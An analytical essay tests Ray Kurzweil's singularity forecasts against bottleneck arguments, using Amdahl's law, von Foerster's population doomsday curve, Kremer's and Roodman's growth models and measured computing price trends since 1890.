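# Do bottlenecks block Kurzweil's singularity?

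## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the bottleneck argument

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast that it breaks with all earlier history and people can no longer follow it with their unaided brains. The idea goes back to the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann remarked that accelerating progress seemed to approach a singularity in human affairs. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge spread the word "singularity" in the 1980s and 1990s. Its best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer who worked on machine recognition of text and speech. He expects the singularity around 2045 and bases that forecast on a general law about how technology grows.

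Kurzweil's critics who make the bottleneck argument can grant that some technologies improve very fast, but they deny that this is enough. They argue that progress needs several things at once, such as materials, money, skilled people, experiments and permission, and that the slowest of them sets the overall pace.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) starts from positive feedback in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. Engineers use one generation of computers to design the next, so they improve their tools faster as the tools get better. A quantity that grows at a rate proportional to its size grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in every equal period. Kurzweil sees the same feedback in biology, where the appearance of DNA sped up later evolution, and he treats technology as a continuation of evolution.

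Spending adds to the effect, because people invest more in improving a technology as it delivers more for each dollar, and this raises the growth rate itself. Kurzweil (2005) notes in *The Singularity Is Near* that the computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s and took in more than a trillion dollars a year by the time he wrote.

No single method of computing, or "paradigm" in Kurzweil's terms, can sustain exponential growth forever. His standard example is the shrinking of transistors on a flat chip, the trend behind Moore's law. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, starting slowly, rising steeply and levelling off near some natural limit. In 2001 Kurzweil expected transistor shrinking to end no later than 2019, with features only a few atoms wide. A new paradigm then takes over and begins its own S-curve from a higher starting point, so the successive curves add up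 to a continuing exponential. He counted at least four such changes of paradigm in the history of computing and expected three-dimensional circuits to bring the next. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, a review he first wrote in 2005, calls Moore's law the key to Kurzweil's case for thinking machines. But if Kurzweil is right that new paradigms take over, it matters rather little whether Moore's law continues.

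His essay also contains a small mathematical model, which is interesting partly for what it leaves out. Let V stand for computing power per dollar and W for the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that people add to W at a rate proportional to V. Together these give

dW/dt = kW, and therefore W(t) = W₀e^(kt),

where k is a constant. This is ordinary exponential growth. He then brings in N, the yearly spending on computation, and lets it grow exponentially as well, at a rate g. Now

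dW/dt = kN₀e^(gt) · W,

so the growth rate of knowledge, kN₀e^(gt), rises exponentially too. Kurzweil's name for this is "double" exponential growth. (The last formula he prints for this case has, on a literal reading, a growth rate that climbs only in a straight line. His equations do yield the stronger result.)

In Kurzweil's model, only computation produces knowledge. The equations leave out engineers, test runs and factories, so a shortage of any of them can't slow progress in the model. Each hour of computation also yields as much new knowledge as the last, however much people already know. Kurzweil also assumes that spending on computers grows exponentially. It can outpace the rest of the economy for decades, but not indefinitely, since it would eventually exceed the whole economy.

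### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil holds that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. He therefore concludes, in both the 2001 essay and the 2005 book, that the twenty-first century will bring roughly twenty thousand years of progress, measured at the rate when the century began.

The sum is easy to redo. Call the rate in 2000 one year of progress per year. Count each decade at the rate with which it closes, and the first decade yields 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the next yields 40, and the tenth yields 10,240. The total is 20,460. But progress reaches the closing rate only at the very end of each decade. If it doubles smoothly, the total is

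∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10 / ln 2)(2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

Two of Kurzweil's other figures also fit the closing-rate count. He says the twentieth century amounted to about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000 (in 2001 he had said 25), and that the next hundred years' worth would take only 25 years.

| Way of counting | Progress in the 21st century | Progress in the 20th century | Time from 2000 to make 100 years of progress |
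|---|---|---|---|
| Each decade at its opening rate | 10,230 years | 10 years | 34 years |
| Smooth doubling | 14,800 years | 14 years | 30 years |
| Each decade at its closing rate | 20,460 years | 20 years | 25 years |
| Kurzweil's figures in 2005 | about 20,000 years | about 20 years | 25 years |

The overstatement is modest. By any of these counts, progress in the twenty-first century is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times that in the twentieth, and Kurzweil's argument depends on that ratio.

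The premise of a doubling every decade deserves more suspicion than the arithmetic, because progress has no natural unit. Kurzweil measures it by the gaps between milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, and on a logarithmic graph the shrinking gaps fall roughly along a straight line. To show that the pattern doesn't depend on his own choice of events, he combined fifteen lists from different sources and found the same trend. This is a fair answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but it does less to rule out a bias that the compilers may share. They all look back from roughly the same present, and a recent invention can seem more important than an equally important one from 1500.

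Even if one accepts the doubling, the quantity stays finite at every date, whether growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time, or double exponential, with a shrinking one. A finite-time explosion, in which the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, requires faster growth. It occurs, for instance, when each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 16 years and the next ones 8, 4, 2 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 32 years.

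If the rate of progress doubles every decade, progress never becomes infinite in a finite time. Successive blocks of twenty years' progress, measured at the 2000 rate, take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their total duration grows without limit as more blocks are added. Kurzweil's figures can suggest otherwise. He writes that the twenty years of progress after 2000 would take fourteen calendar years, and the next twenty only seven. If the time kept halving, to 3.5 years, then 1.75 and so on, progress would become infinite by 2028.

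Kurzweil predicts very fast but finite growth. He explains the mathematical term "singularity" with the function 1/x, which exceeds every bound as x approaches zero, but in 2001 he wrote of technology that "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he repeated that the word is a metaphor for the limits of present human understanding. A proof that nothing physical can grow to infinity therefore does not refute his forecast. To refute it, a critic has to show that growth slows down well before it becomes too fast to follow.

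### The dates 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil has forecast human-level AI for 2029 since his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. By this he means a machine that passes the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing in text. He has a bet on the forecast with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and Kurzweil says their rules make the test much harder than other versions.

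Kurzweil puts the singularity later, in 2045. In the questions and answers he wrote to accompany *The Singularity Is Near*, he says that the machine intelligence people create in a single year will by then be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs his calculation. Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so some ten billion brains perform 10²⁶. He expects that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. That budget would buy a billion thousand-dollar computers, which together would match the human race. Kurzweil doesn't call this the singularity because he thinks the expansion of intelligence is too small. By the mid-2040s, he expects a thousand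 dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. Each thousand-dollar computer would then match the human race, and a trillion dollars would still buy a billion of them a year.

AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why that multiple should mark the event. If machines with the capacity of all humanity don't transform the world in the early 2030s, the calculation gives no reason why machines with a billion times that capacity must, though the later date might serve as an upper bound. A thinking machine also needs software, which Kurzweil agrees matters as much as hardware. He expects brain science to supply it, but AI Impacts points out that he never gives a timeline for that work as he does for hardware.

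Kurzweil's hardware schedule is steep. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ is a billionfold increase, or about thirty doublings, and he leaves at most fifteen years or so for them. That requires a doubling about every six months, but in 2005 he put the pace at the time at about one a year. The 2045 date therefore depends on the second exponential, the growth of the growth rate. In 2024 Kurzweil said computing power per dollar was doubling about every sixteen months, and at that pace thirty doublings take forty years. He still kept the 2045 date, now describing the singularity as a merger with AI that extends human minds many millions-fold.

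### The bottleneck argument

For any field of technology, the argument runs as follows.

1. Progress in the field needs several inputs or steps together.
2. More of one input cannot make up for the lack of another.
3. At least one necessary input improves slowly, and progress elsewhere does little to speed it up.
4. No method that avoids the slow input arrives in time.

Therefore the field as a whole ends up improving at about the pace of the slow input, however fast the others improve.

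Computer designers know the core of this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a machine helps only with the part of a job that many processors can share. Suppose a fraction p of a process becomes s times faster while the rest stays as it was. The whole then runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If 95 hours of a 100-hour job are sped up tenfold, the whole job goes about 6.9 times faster. Speeding up those hours a hundredfold makes the job 16.8 times faster, and a thousandfold makes it 19.6 times faster. Even if they took no time at all, the job would go only 20 times faster, because the other five hours would remain.

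Kurzweil asks what a thousand scientists could accomplish if each were a thousand times more intelligent and worked a thousand times faster than a scientist today. He answers that one year would be like a millennium, and that at a million times the speed, an hour would bring a century of progress. But suppose that scientists today spend 5 per cent of their working time waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up. Scientists working a thousand times faster would then make only about twenty years of progress in a year. Those working a million times faster would do hardly better, making about twenty hours of progress in an hour.

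Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but the 5 per cent figure needs defending, because Kurzweil's scientists are also far more intelligent and might learn the same from fewer experiments. If they cut the share of research that can't be sped up from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the maximum speedup rises from 20-fold to 100-fold. Even a 20-fold speedup would fit a century of research into five years, which many people would call a revolution, though it falls far short of a century in an hour.

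Economists have more precise measures of the same problem. One is the elasticity of output with respect to an input, which is the percentage by which output changes when that input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. If a laboratory hires 1 per cent more researchers and produces 0.4 per cent more results, the elasticity is 0.4. If the elasticity stays at 0.4 over a wide range, doubling the number of researchers will produce only about 32 per cent more results.

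The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), describes how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which users change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If lorries become 10 per cent cheaper relative to drivers' wages, and a haulage firm responds by keeping about 5 per cent more lorries per driver, σ is roughly 0.5. Even if lorries became free, the firm could not deliver much more, since every lorry on the road needs a driver. In general, when σ is below one, each input is essential, and an unlimited supply of one brings only a limited gain while the other stays fixed. When σ is above one, the abundant input can increasingly replace the scarce one. Amdahl's process is the extreme case in which σ is zero, because every job needs both of its parts in fixed amounts.

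But new technology can change σ, as a self-driving lorry quickly would, at least for this firm. So a σ below one supports the premise that inputs cannot replace one another with the methods people have now, but people may still find a different method.

### Cap, delay and bypass

How likely that is depends partly on the kind of constraint. Some constraints are physical. Atoms have a certain size, and nobody can observe a treatment's ten-year effects in less than ten years without relying on indirect signs. Others are economic, where people know how to remove the obstacle but the capital or skilled labour costs more than anyone will pay. Institutional constraints are laws, permits, professional rules and settled habits, which people could choose to change but sometimes have good reason to keep. Kurzweil was aware of the whole range. In his 2005 book, the chapter responding to critics has headings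 on Malthus, government regulation and the slowness of social institutions. Many obstacles are a mixture. An electricity shortage, for example, may come from the price of a power station or from the years it takes to get one approved.

A bottleneck can cap growth at a ceiling, delay it, or be bypassed. In a bypass, people adopt another method that avoids the constraint, and growth continues.

An obstacle of fixed size can only delay a trend that keeps growing exponentially. If a quantity doubles every year, needing a thousand times more of it than expected adds about ten years. For the same reason, Kurzweil notes that his estimate of the brain's capacity could be wrong by orders of magnitude and move his dates by only a few years. He equates a factor of 100 with about six years at the pace of 2001. A constraint can cap the trend only if it acts on the growth itself, as experiments that don't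 speed up do in Amdahl's law.

Whether an outcome counts as a cap or a bypass also depends on what one measures. The size of atoms caps how far transistors can shrink, but if engineers then raise computing power per dollar by stacking circuits in layers, they have bypassed that cap for computing as a whole. The law therefore risks becoming empty, because a defender can always widen the category until it includes some growth, or say of any stalled field that the next paradigm has yet to arrive. Kurzweil's forecast avoids this problem because it gives dates. If a new method arrived thirty years late, it might vindicate the law, but the forecast of a singularity in 2045 would still be wrong.

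The law therefore contains an answer to the bottleneck argument. Kurzweil accepts that each method runs into a constraint, and predicts that a new method will take over when it does. He treats human slowness as another such constraint. To the objection that progress cannot keep accelerating because people will be unable to keep up, he replies that machine intelligence will do the work in their place. He and his critics can agree on every premise of the argument except the last, that no method which avoids the slow input will arrive in time.

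Kurzweil rejects that premise on both historical and theoretical grounds. His historical evidence comes mostly from computing, where by his count one method has repeatedly replaced another. In 2001 he could point to several possible successors already under research, including carbon nanotubes, optical computing and three-dimensional silicon. Buyers also don't much care how a device works if it gives them more computing power per dollar. These conditions make it easier to get around a bottleneck, but they don't obviously hold in other fields. For example, a cheaper way of designing drugs doesn't help a regulator find out whether a drug harms patients after ten years.

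Kurzweil's theoretical reason is that an evolving technology has "relatively unbounded" resources, unlike rabbits in Australia, which multiply until food and space run out. These resources are the tools that each stage provides for the next and the variety of the surroundings, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He grants that matter and energy ultimately limit computation, but argues that this limit won't matter in this century. His list omits money, time for experiments and permission, which are mostly what the bottleneck argument is about.

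## World population: an extrapolated singularity that did not arrive

Like computing power, world population once seemed to be growing toward a singularity at a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. Their formula predicted that the number of people on Earth would become infinite on that day. The date was von Foerster's birthday, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) pointed out, and the three were probably at least half joking. They also described a finite-time explosion, which is more than Kurzweil claims. But their curve fitted almost two thousand years of data, and it kept matching the actual population for three decades after publication.

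### The formula and the figures

Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people may do the opposite, because they can communicate and join forces against nature. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N. The solution has the form

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k,

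where t is the date and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. The authors took 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the constants that fitted best. They obtained K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.990 and t₀ = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The margin of error on t₀ was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was never serious.

Since k is almost 1, the formula roughly divides 179 billion by the number of years left. The table gives its values for the start of each year. The actual figures up to 1990 come from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*. The figure for 2000 is based on DeLong (1998), who put the population at 6 billion shortly before that date, and the 2024 figure is the United Nations estimate that IBTimes UK reports.

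| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | about 6 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

Until about 1990 the formula's predictions were, if anything, too low. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the formula was more accurate than many demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s, and actual population fell below its predictions in about 1993.

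The growth rate had peaked long before, at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), though IBTimes UK cites a peak of about 2.3 per cent in 1963. To stay on the curve, population had to grow by 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. In Kremer's series it grew by about 1.9 per cent a year in the 1970s and 1.8 per cent in the 1980s. Growth was therefore already below the required rate in the 1970s. But population had started about 8 per cent above the curve and stayed above it until the 1990s, so a check of total population alone in 1985 would have seemed to support the forecast.

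### How people and ideas fed each other

Von Foerster and his colleagues had a good curve but no economic theory behind it. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one. In his model, output depends on the level of technology A, the population p and a fixed amount of land, which he sets equal to one:

Y = A p^α, with α between 0 and 1.

Because land is fixed, each extra person adds less output than the last, and income per head, A p^(α−1), falls as people multiply. Kremer then follows the eighteenth-century economist Thomas Malthus. While income per head is above some minimum, ȳ, population grows, and below it population shrinks. In the simplest version this adjustment is immediate, so technology alone sets the population:

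p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)).

The remaining link runs from people to technology. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An idea also costs no more to invent if a billion people use it than if a thousand do. The growth rate of technology is therefore gp, where g stands for research productivity per person. When technology grows by 1 per cent, the population equation raises p by 1/(1−α) per cent. It follows that

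(1/p) dp/dt = cp, where c = g/(1−α).

So the growth rate doubles whenever the population doubles, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before, which is the pattern of a finite-time explosion. Solving the equation from a starting population p₀ gives

p(t) = p₀ / (1 − cp₀t),

which becomes infinite at t = 1/(cp₀). This is von Foerster's curve with k equal to one.

The model includes a bottleneck, the fixed supply of land, but new ideas increase the number of people that land can support. If α is two-thirds, which Kremer thinks plausible for a farming society, doubling A multiplies that number by eight.

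Over very long periods the data roughly fit this pattern. In Kremer's figures, annual population growth was less than 0.001 per cent before 10,000 BC, 0.037 per cent from then until the year 1, and 0.073 per cent from the year 1 to 1600. The early numbers are educated guesses, but growth was clearly tiny then and much faster later.

Kremer's other test compares isolated regions, so it doesn't depend on the time trend. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. If larger populations produce more ideas, the largest of these regions should have advanced furthest by the time Columbus reconnected them. Around 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania's people lacked even fire-making and the boomerang, and those on Flinders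 Island had died out. Kremer calculates that this ranking by size had a 1 in 120 chance of arising at random. That is striking for five data points, though a big continent has other advantages, such as more species to domesticate. The model also predicts far too few people for the Americas relative to the Old World.

### Richer parents, fewer children

The loop runs from people to ideas, from ideas to output and from output back to people. The last of these links broke. Families in the richest countries had been getting smaller since the nineteenth century, and from the 1960s the effect was large enough to lower the growth rate of the world's population.

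No resource had run out. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, a 1960 report on the forecast, noted that food production in advanced countries was well ahead of population and that the United States had a burdensome crop surplus. Newsbomb's *Ο κόσμος θα τελειώσει σε δύο εβδομάδες, Παρασκευή και 13* (2026) explains that the population had grown earlier mainly because medicine, sanitation and food kept more children alive. Once fewer children died, parents had fewer children, and contraception and city life reinforced the fall in births.

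Kremer models this slowdown by letting population growth rise with income at first and then fall. When wages are higher, for example, parents give up more income to spend time on children, and families spend more on educating each child. He also drops the assumption that population adjusts immediately. As the number of people rises, ideas start to arrive faster than families can grow, so income per head goes up. Eventually it passes the level at which parents choose smaller families, which ends the acceleration. Kremer published this in 1993, when the slowdown was already visible in his own data, so it doesn't count as a prediction.

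Von Foerster and his colleagues recognized that the birth rate was the key variable. They thought that cutting it to about half its 1960 level would take a deliberate control mechanism, perhaps heavy taxes on large families. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Some governments, above all China's, pressured parents to have fewer children, but in most countries parents made that decision themselves. The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026) reports a United Nations projection that population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline.

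If that projection holds, population will reach a cap. The slow input was parents' time and willingness to raise children, and greater wealth reduced it. A forecaster who asked only whether the world could feed more people would have missed this constraint. This doesn't refute Kurzweil, who forecasts technology, not population. But it shows that a feedback loop can hold for thousands of years and then break within a few decades.

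### World output and the year 2047

Economic output can keep accelerating even if population does not. David Roodman, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world economy produces) from 10,000 BC to 2019. Larger economies can invest more in research, so Roodman allowed the growth rate to rise with output. He also added random shocks to represent events such as the Black Death.

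One of his examples shows where the acceleration comes from. If an economy doubles its labour, capital and skills, its output doubles. If it also doubles its technology, output quadruples, leaving four times as much to invest in every input. In the next round, each input triples and output rises ninefold.

Fitted to history, the model predicts infinite output in 2047 (the median estimate), with a 95 per cent range of sixteen years either side. Roodman calculates a 1 in 10⁶⁹ probability that no explosion ever comes. But the range and the probability both assume that the equation is right, and von Foerster's turned out to be wrong. The closeness of 2047 to Kurzweil's 2045 also means little, since Kurzweil derived his date from the price of computing.

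All four of Roodman's data points since 1990 lie low in the range that the model predicts from earlier history. On the simple curve through his data, world output would reach 500 trillion dollars in 2037. Output was 74 trillion in 2019, so reaching that level would require average growth of about 11 per cent a year, whereas growth from 2000 to 2019 averaged a little under 4 per cent.

Another problem is that much of the model's acceleration comes from the old loop, in which more output meant more people. As Roodman himself says, most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so growth in output before then was mostly growth in population.

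Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could either explode or collapse, not as a literal prediction. When he lets growth use up natural resources in a simulation, the explosion turns into a collapse. In a later version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), he keeps the median date of 2047 but contrasts it with a conventional forecast that he calls reasonable. In that forecast, growth settles at 2.5 per cent a year or less as population growth slows and poorer countries finish catching up.

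### Two per cent a year

The American record looks much more like the conventional forecast. The economist Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth in the United States has been stable at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. A graph of income per person in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) shows large departures from the 2 per cent line during the Great Depression and the wartime recovery, after which the economy returned to it. At that rate income doubles every 35 years and rises nearly twentyfold in 150. This growth is exponential, but it has not accelerated, even though the period includes electricity, the car, the computer and the internet. Perhaps those inventions kept growth from slowing down.

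The economist Robert Gordon is more pessimistic. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the century after 1870 was exceptional because its great inventions brought changes that can happen only once, such as getting running water and electric light at home. He also describes "headwinds" to growth, which include rising inequality, stagnating education, an ageing population and debt, according to the publisher's summary at the bookseller John Smith's. Growth per person exceeded 2.5 per cent during the internet boom of 1995 to 2001 but had fallen to notably less than 2 per cent by the time Harvard Magazine reviewed the book in 2016, according to that review. Gordon expected slow productivity growth to last at least another quarter of a century, or until about 2041, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' review.

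The headwinds are the stronger part of his case, because a country that has already sent most of its young people through school cannot get the same boost from schooling again. His point that past inventions were unrepeatable doesn't show that new ones will be smaller, and Kurzweil would reply that the next great change is always a different one.

Neither Gordon's list nor anything else about the twentieth century is needed, though, to reconcile steady growth with the earlier acceleration. Kremer shows that one research equation, which he takes from Jones, can produce both:

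dA/dt = g p^ψ A^φ.

The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects new research. If φ is below one, each further 1 per cent improvement in technology takes more research than the last. The exponent ψ describes how research output responds to the number of people. If population grows at a steady rate n regardless of output, technology eventually grows at the rate ψn/(1−φ). Kremer picks φ = 0.4 and ψ = 1.2, so with population growing at 1 per cent a year, technology grows at 1.2 × 1 / 0.6 = 2 per cent a year. In a Malthusian world, where output determines population, the same values produce von Foerster's explosion. Kremer chose the values to match both facts, so the fit doesn't test the theory. It does show that growth could stop accelerating without any change in how research works, once higher output no longer led to a larger population.

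On this account, growth will eventually fade if population stops growing, although for some time a larger share of people could go into research.

### Machines in place of the missing people

A defender of Kurzweil can accept all of this and reply that the researchers who produce ideas need not be human. If machines can do research, an economy can again turn output into researchers by building more machines, without the twenty years it takes to raise a person. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion, and Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will raise growth rates.

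Kremer's numbers give a rough idea of how strong the restored loop would have to be. With φ = 0.4 and ψ = 1.2, research effort has to rise by 0.5 per cent for every 1 per cent improvement in technology to keep growth steady. In the old farming world, a 1 per cent improvement brought 3 per cent more people, far more than needed. In the modern case, it comes with 0.5 per cent more people, exactly enough. For growth to accelerate, machines would have to raise research effort by more than 0.5 per cent for every 1 per cent improvement, and keep doing so. If new ideas are harder to find than Kremer's values imply, the threshold is higher.

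The reply also assumes that machines can replace researchers in all of their work. If people still have to choose the questions or run the experiments, the number of people still limits research, and Jones expects such "weak links" to delay the large gains. The reply further assumes that the owners of the new wealth will keep spending it on more machine researchers. This may seem safe while the investment is profitable, but for most of history it would also have seemed safe to assume that richer parents would have more children.

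Roodman's curve can't show when these conditions will hold, because it extrapolates from a time when the loop was working. Forecasting the next explosion requires a separate estimate of when machines will be able to close the loop again.

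## Computing power per dollar since 1890

Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing, where the record is long and the product is fairly easy to measure. He plotted 49 machines by the number of calculations per second that a thousand dollars would buy, adjusted for inflation. They range from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 United States census to the personal computers of the late 1990s, and they span five successive technologies: electromechanical machines, relays (switches that an electric current opens and closes), vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which hold many transistors on one chip. By his reckoning, computing power per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

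Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic graph, but Kurzweil's points bent upwards. He fitted them with the formula

C = 10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11),

where C is calculations per second per thousand dollars and y is the year. The doubling time in this formula shrinks from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000. It should then have reached about eleven months by 2020, on its way to eight months by 2045. More than two decades of later data can test that.

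### An assumption about research

In the theory behind the curve, dW/dt = kW, where W is knowledge about building computers, so engineers who know twice as much learn twice as fast. Kurzweil calls the model conservative because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. For example, a better circuit and a better processor design together bring more than the sum of their separate gains. But this concerns the value of innovations once found, not how hard the next one is to find.

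The exponent φ from Kremer's research equation makes the assumption visible:

dW/dt = kW^φ.

Kurzweil in effect sets φ to one. If φ is one-half, a doubling of knowledge speeds up research by only 41 per cent. Knowledge then grows roughly with the square of time, and each doubling takes about 41 per cent longer than the last. If φ is above one, the equation makes knowledge infinite within a finite time. With a constant research effort, only a φ of exactly one gives exponential growth. A century of steady doubling would therefore be a strange coincidence, unless some other input grew fast enough to compensate.

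### Has the doubling time kept shortening?

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 devices. One unit on his scale is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. By 2006, a unit of computing power cost about seven trillion times less than it had when people computed by hand.

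Since no single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, Nordhaus had to link several tests into a chain, and errors could have built up along it. He checked for such errors by having a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The computer was 470 billion times faster than a person by direct measurement and 410 billion times faster by the chained index, which is very close over such a range.

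Nordhaus's series does not show the smooth early acceleration in Kurzweil's. Costs hardly fell before the Second World War, and *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001) put the gain over the whole preceding century at perhaps a factor of ten. The trend changed most probably around 1944, when costs began to halve every year and a half. A smooth curve through data that are flat for decades and then steep will bend upwards, which can look like gradual acceleration even when most of the change came in one jump.

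*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) measured the cost of computation on ordinary processors and graphics chips for the years after 2000. The table converts Nordhaus's rates up to 2006, and Coyle and Hampton's after that, into doubling times for computing power per dollar. The two series aren't exactly comparable because Nordhaus priced whole computers and Coyle and Hampton priced chips. The last column gives the doubling time in Kurzweil's formula at the middle of each period.

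| Period | Measured doubling time (years) | Kurzweil's formula (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2005–2015, ordinary processors | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 2006–2015, graphics chips | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 2015–2022, ordinary processors | 21 | 1.0 |
| 2015–2022, graphics chips | 3.7 | 1.0 |

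When Kurzweil wrote his essay, his claim of a doubling every year was about right. But the doubling time had lengthened for four decades before it dropped in the 1980s, and it has lengthened again since. The figure of 21 years is probably too high. It averages four tests, and on one of them computation became more expensive after 2015, perhaps because AI raised demand for processors that do well on that test. The other three tests together give a doubling time of about eight years.

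More recent figures don't show a return to the old pace. Nvidia's top gaming card of 2017, the GTX 1080 Ti, had a list price of 699 dollars and could do 11.3 trillion 32-bit calculations a second. The RTX 5090 of 2025 costs 1,999 dollars and does about 105 trillion. After inflation, a dollar buys roughly four times as much computing power, a doubling every 3.8 years. This compares only two products, but the result is close to the figure of 3.7 years. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI, whose data on graphics chips Coyle and Hampton used, gave a somewhat faster estimate for AI hardware. It estimated that performance per dollar improved by around 30 per cent a year, doubling in a little over two and a half years.

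Kurzweil forecast that in 2023 a thousand dollars would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain. At the list price of the RTX 5090 graphics card, a thousand dollars buys about 5 × 10¹³ 32-bit calculations per second, roughly 1/400 of his forecast. He was thinking of simple neural-network calculations, so the card's advertised speed for its lowest-precision arithmetic is a fairer comparison. Even at that speed, a thousand dollars buys only about a twelfth of what he forecast, and the price doesn't include the rest of the computer.

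Kurzweil said in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009) that computing power per dollar had risen a billionfold since he was a student at MIT and would do so again in the next 25 years. That requires a doubling every ten months until 2034. If graphics chips keep improving at the rate they have since 2015, the gain over those 25 years will be roughly 250-fold. Lower-precision arithmetic might multiply that gain by about thirty, but the total would still be far below a billionfold.

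The slowdown also affects Kurzweil's 2045 date. If each doubling takes 3.7 years, the thirty or so doublings he needs after the early 2030s would take about 110 years.

### Tuomi's critique of Moore's law

Many people know the growth of computing as Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then research director of Fairchild Semiconductor and later a founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chips had doubled every year. In 1975 he expected that by the end of the decade the number on the most complex chips would double about every two years. The popular version of the law, a doubling every 18 months, did not come from Moore.

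In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the computer scientist Ilkka Tuomi argued that the industry had not followed any of the common versions of Moore's law. The number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then every 33 months, and in the early Pentium families only every 54 months. The number rose quickly again when Intel began to put large amounts of memory on the processor chip. If the count had doubled every 18 months from the 2,250 transistors of the first microprocessor in 1971, a chip in 2000 would have held about 1.5 billion transistors, but the Pentium 4 had 42 million.

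Tuomi also looked at prices. By the early 1990s, economists had found that computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 20 to 30 per cent a year. At those rates they halve in 37 to 23 months, which is slower than the popular law. (Tuomi gives 45 and 32 months, but those are doubling times for something that grows by 20 or 30 per cent a year.)

Kurzweil replied in *Exponential Growth an Illusion?* He already had a basis for a defence in his 2001 essay, which said that transistor counts are only one factor and that speed per unit of cost is the better measure. A price that falls by 20 per cent every year is also falling exponentially, so Tuomi's figures cast doubt on the speed of the trend more than on its shape.

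Nordhaus's data also support Kurzweil on the speed of improvement, at least for the 1990s. Many of the price studies that Tuomi cites value a computer by features such as its memory and clock speed. Nordhaus measured how fast computers complete set tasks, and found much steeper price falls. The choice of tasks makes some difference. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar improved at a logarithmic rate of 52 per cent a year on a test for personal computers and 62 per cent on his own index. Tuomi was right about transistor counts and about how carelessly people quoted Moore, but less right about computing power per dollar, the measure Kurzweil's argument uses.

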